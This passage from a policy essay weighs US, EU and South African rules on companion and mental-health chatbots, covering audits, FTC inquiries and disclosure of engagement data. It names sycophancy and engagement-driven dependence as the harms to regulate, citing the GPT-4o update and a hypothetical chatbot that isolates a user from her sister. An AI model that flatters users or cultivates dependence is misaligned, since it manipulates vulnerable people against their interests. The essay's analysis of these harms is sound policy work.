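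The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) included chatbots in the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills for children. Companies would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, give them a crisis line if they bring up suicide, and advise them to take a break after three continuous hours. None of the chatbot provisions limits flattery. The most useful part here may be a four-year National Institutes of Health study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including loneliness and social isolation.

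The House passed the package on 29 June 2026 and sent it to the Senate. States could still give minors greater protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the package "toothless". Senate committees have advanced their own bills, including the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office.

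| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Sycophancy | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | In force | No | Break reminders for minors |
| New York companion law | In force | No | Repeated notices only |
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | In force | No | No |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | In force | No | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | Only if manipulative and seriously harmful | Only if manipulative and seriously harmful |
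| Washington HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Excessive praise of minors | Yes, for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not directly | Yes, for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; audits start in July 2027 | Not marked by Gluck and Fryc | Time limits for minors |
| Federal KIDS Act | Passed the House; not law | No | Break advice for minors |

### What the federal agencies are doing

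The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has left most of this market alone. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used to treat children. The committee can only advise, and the FDA's questions concerned products that claim to treat an illness. Two months later, the agency's new guidance on wellness products didn't specifically address AI, and by late November 2026 the agency had not authorised a mental health chatbot.

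The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked more relevant questions. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from user engagement with their companion chatbots, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Good answers would show how large the revenue conflict is at each company.

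But the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is a study, and the agency's studies are slow. It began a similar one on social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The subpoenas followed recent safety incidents, but the early reports described no specific conduct, so the investigation may not cover flattery.

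The FTC could do a good deal about sycophancy without a new law, because it can already act against deceptive advertising. If a company claims that its app doesn't just tell users what they want to hear, the agency could demand the training signals and test results that support the claim. This wouldn't affect companies that make no such claim.

### An evaluator that companies don't choose

A trusted evaluator would test every major emotional chatbot with the same methods and publish the results. This would mainly reduce the rivalry conflict, since no vendor would decide what its competitors' scores meant. It would also reduce the liability conflict if courts and regulators relied on the evaluator's definition of safety instead of the company's.

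The computing would be cheap. VERA-MH costs about $1.10 per conversation. At that rate, simulating 100 users who each have one conversation a day for 90 days would cost about $9,900. The real figure would be higher because the chatbot would have to process its memories of earlier conversations, but a large company could afford even ten times as much. Such a test could show whether Hearth gradually discourages Dana from seeing her sister. Clinicians' time would cost more than computing, and the evaluator would have to keep writing new personas so that companies couldn't train on the old ones.

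When companies choose and pay their evaluators, independence is harder to secure because an evaluator that gives bad scores may lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings.

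Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pooled payment. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than excessive agreement. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can affect what they report, and it suggests that states should assign the auditors required by laws like SB 1119.

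Pooled funding needs enough contributors. A $2 million evaluation programme would cost companion apps about 1.7% of their estimated $120 million revenue for 2025. If makers of general-purpose chatbots also contributed, the programme would cost a tiny share of the combined revenue. But those makers would then provide most of the money, so a law should fix contributions in advance and prevent anyone from withdrawing them after a bad result. A pool mostly reduces the conflict of interest that comes from rivalry, because a company that pays into it still earns more when people talk for longer.

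Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a similar measure considered in Virginia on independent verification organisations for AI, though it is not specific to emotional support.

### Publishing what companies measure

A rule that made companies publish engagement figures would address the revenue conflict more directly. The figures might include how long people spend with a chatbot, how often they come back, and how many of their visits follow a notification. A similar law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions.

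Average usage would hide the heaviest users, who matter most. Suppose 990 of an app's users talk to it for five minutes a day and 10 talk to it for three hours. The average is 6.75 minutes, which looks harmless. A useful rule would therefore require companies to report the whole distribution of daily use, including the heaviest 1% of users, and the share of those users who still use the app six months later.

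Publishing engagement figures would cost little because companies already collect them. The bigger problem is that people could misread them. An app that helps people through bad nights may have many long sessions, and a newspaper might call it the country's most addictive app. Companies could also improve their figures without helping anyone, for example by logging users out after an hour and letting them log straight back in. The figures would therefore be a reason to look more closely at an app, but they wouldn't measure how safe it is.

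A/B test results would be more revealing than engagement figures because they can show that a particular change made people use a product heavily, not just that they do. An outside evaluator who had seen the A/B results for OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update and the staff's warning could have asked why the company was releasing it.

Publishing A/B test results is probably the best way to expose the revenue conflict, because it shows what a company chose when commercial results and users' interests may have differed. Companies would like this proposal least. The results contain plans that competitors would want to see, and a large company runs too many tests for anyone to read. Giving outsiders confidential access to the tests behind major releases would be more realistic.

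The rule could also backfire, because some companies would stop measuring harm to users if they had to hand over any result that showed it. So for any major change in how a chatbot talks, the rule would have to require a few measurements, such as whether users felt lonelier after a month. Surveying a few thousand people would cost little for a product with millions of users, though it might delay a release by several weeks.

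An outside body would also need the power to act on a bad result. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes a public health framework for companion bots. A recall would suit a case like the GPT-4o update if the company refused to withdraw it.

### Proof of benefit in South Africa

South African regulators want companies to provide evidence before their products reach the public. PATH, a global health organisation that also hosts a commission on AI and mental wellbeing, is helping them write standards for AI mental health tools. They launched the standards in November 2025 at the G20 Social Summit in Johannesburg.

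Under the South African approach, companies would have to show that their tools improve mental health, and to track, report and respond to harm. In Axios' *AI therapy is booming*, PATH's chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, says companies couldn't avoid this oversight by calling their products "well-being" tools. US wellness companies currently can. The South African approach would therefore reduce the liability conflict more than any of the US laws do. It would also reduce the revenue conflict somewhat, because a company couldn't rely on retention to show that its app works.

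The regulators say they plan to apply the standards to companies that market AI platforms as mental health tools. A companion app marketed for friendship may fall outside them, even if many depressed people use it. A requirement to improve symptoms might not catch sycophancy, since a chatbot can reduce someone's anxiety while making them harder to live with.

Good trials are expensive, particularly for a small company. A trial to detect dependence would need to last much longer than Therabot's eight weeks. Companies also change their models every few months, so a company might replace a chatbot before its trial ends. Regulators could accept smaller studies for minor updates, but they would have to decide which updates are minor, and the GPT-4o update might have looked minor on paper.

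PATH hopes other African countries will adopt the standards. A company could then run one trial for several markets, which would lower the cost per market.

### What strict rules could cost users

A rule can hurt people if it removes a decent product and leaves them with a worse one. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot AI had blocked its wellness app, Ash, in Illinois after the therapy law passed, and had complained to users there that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. This argument serves Slingshot's interests, but it may still be right.

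In Slingshot's own comparison, Ash gave potentially harmful replies to 6.2% of risky prompts, while general-purpose models did so for between 18% and 52%. If a ban made some Ash users switch to the best of those models and the rest stop using chatbots, the number of harmful replies would rise if more than about 34% switched (6.2 ÷ 18). If they switched to the worst model instead, the threshold would be about 12%. The comparison left out the products' usual safeguards and didn't measure flattery, so legislators shouldn't base a law on these figures. But before banning wellness chatbots, they should find out where the users would go.

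The best answer to this objection is to regulate what a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it. Gluck notes that California's and Washington's definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, and may include general-purpose assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. A company might avoid being covered just by removing the unprompted questions.

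Small companies are more likely to leave than large ones. The American Innovators Network argued that the Assembly version of SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $50,000 audit would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns $1 million, and 0.005% at one that earns $1 billion. Woebot closed its therapy app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed this partly on the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements.

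When a small company leaves the market, its users lose something they may depend on, and large companies face less competition. Fees that rise with revenue would help small companies stay, as would free access to a public evaluator's tests. Exempting small companies would be worse, because a two-person company with a rented model can harm a user as badly as OpenAI can.

Monitoring users for signs of harm can also reduce their privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that a company may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to detect suicidal thoughts. Detecting dependence would require keeping and analysing more conversations, since it develops over months. Auditors could start with simulated users and ask real ones for permission to read their conversations, but volunteers may not be typical.

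US law also makes some rules easier to defend than others. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts may apply their strictest test to a law that restricts speech because of its content. They can be more lenient about a law that requires companies to disclose plain facts, and have found that some limits on design features don't restrict speech at all. A rule requiring a notice that Hearth is an AI is therefore probably easier to defend in court than a rule about how much Hearth may praise Dana, which may partly explain why there are so many notices. A ban on daily coins may fall in between.

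Some critics think sycophancy is the wrong target. Ambrose advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or regulate time limits, and prefers parental controls, digital literacy and more research. Parental controls make sense for a 13-year-old but do nothing for Dana, who is an adult. However, a legal limit on how long she may talk to Hearth would be quite intrusive. Published engagement figures and outside tests would give her better information and leave the choice with her.

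Finally, regulators need staff who understand these products, but most people with that knowledge work in the industry or hope to. The FDA can hardly avoid hearing from companies such as Slingshot, but relying on industry is a bigger problem when an agency has no staff who can check what companies tell it. If the FTC obtains records of how a company trains its chatbot, it will need someone who can tell whether the training rewards flattery, and it will have to compete with companies that pay much more to hire that person.
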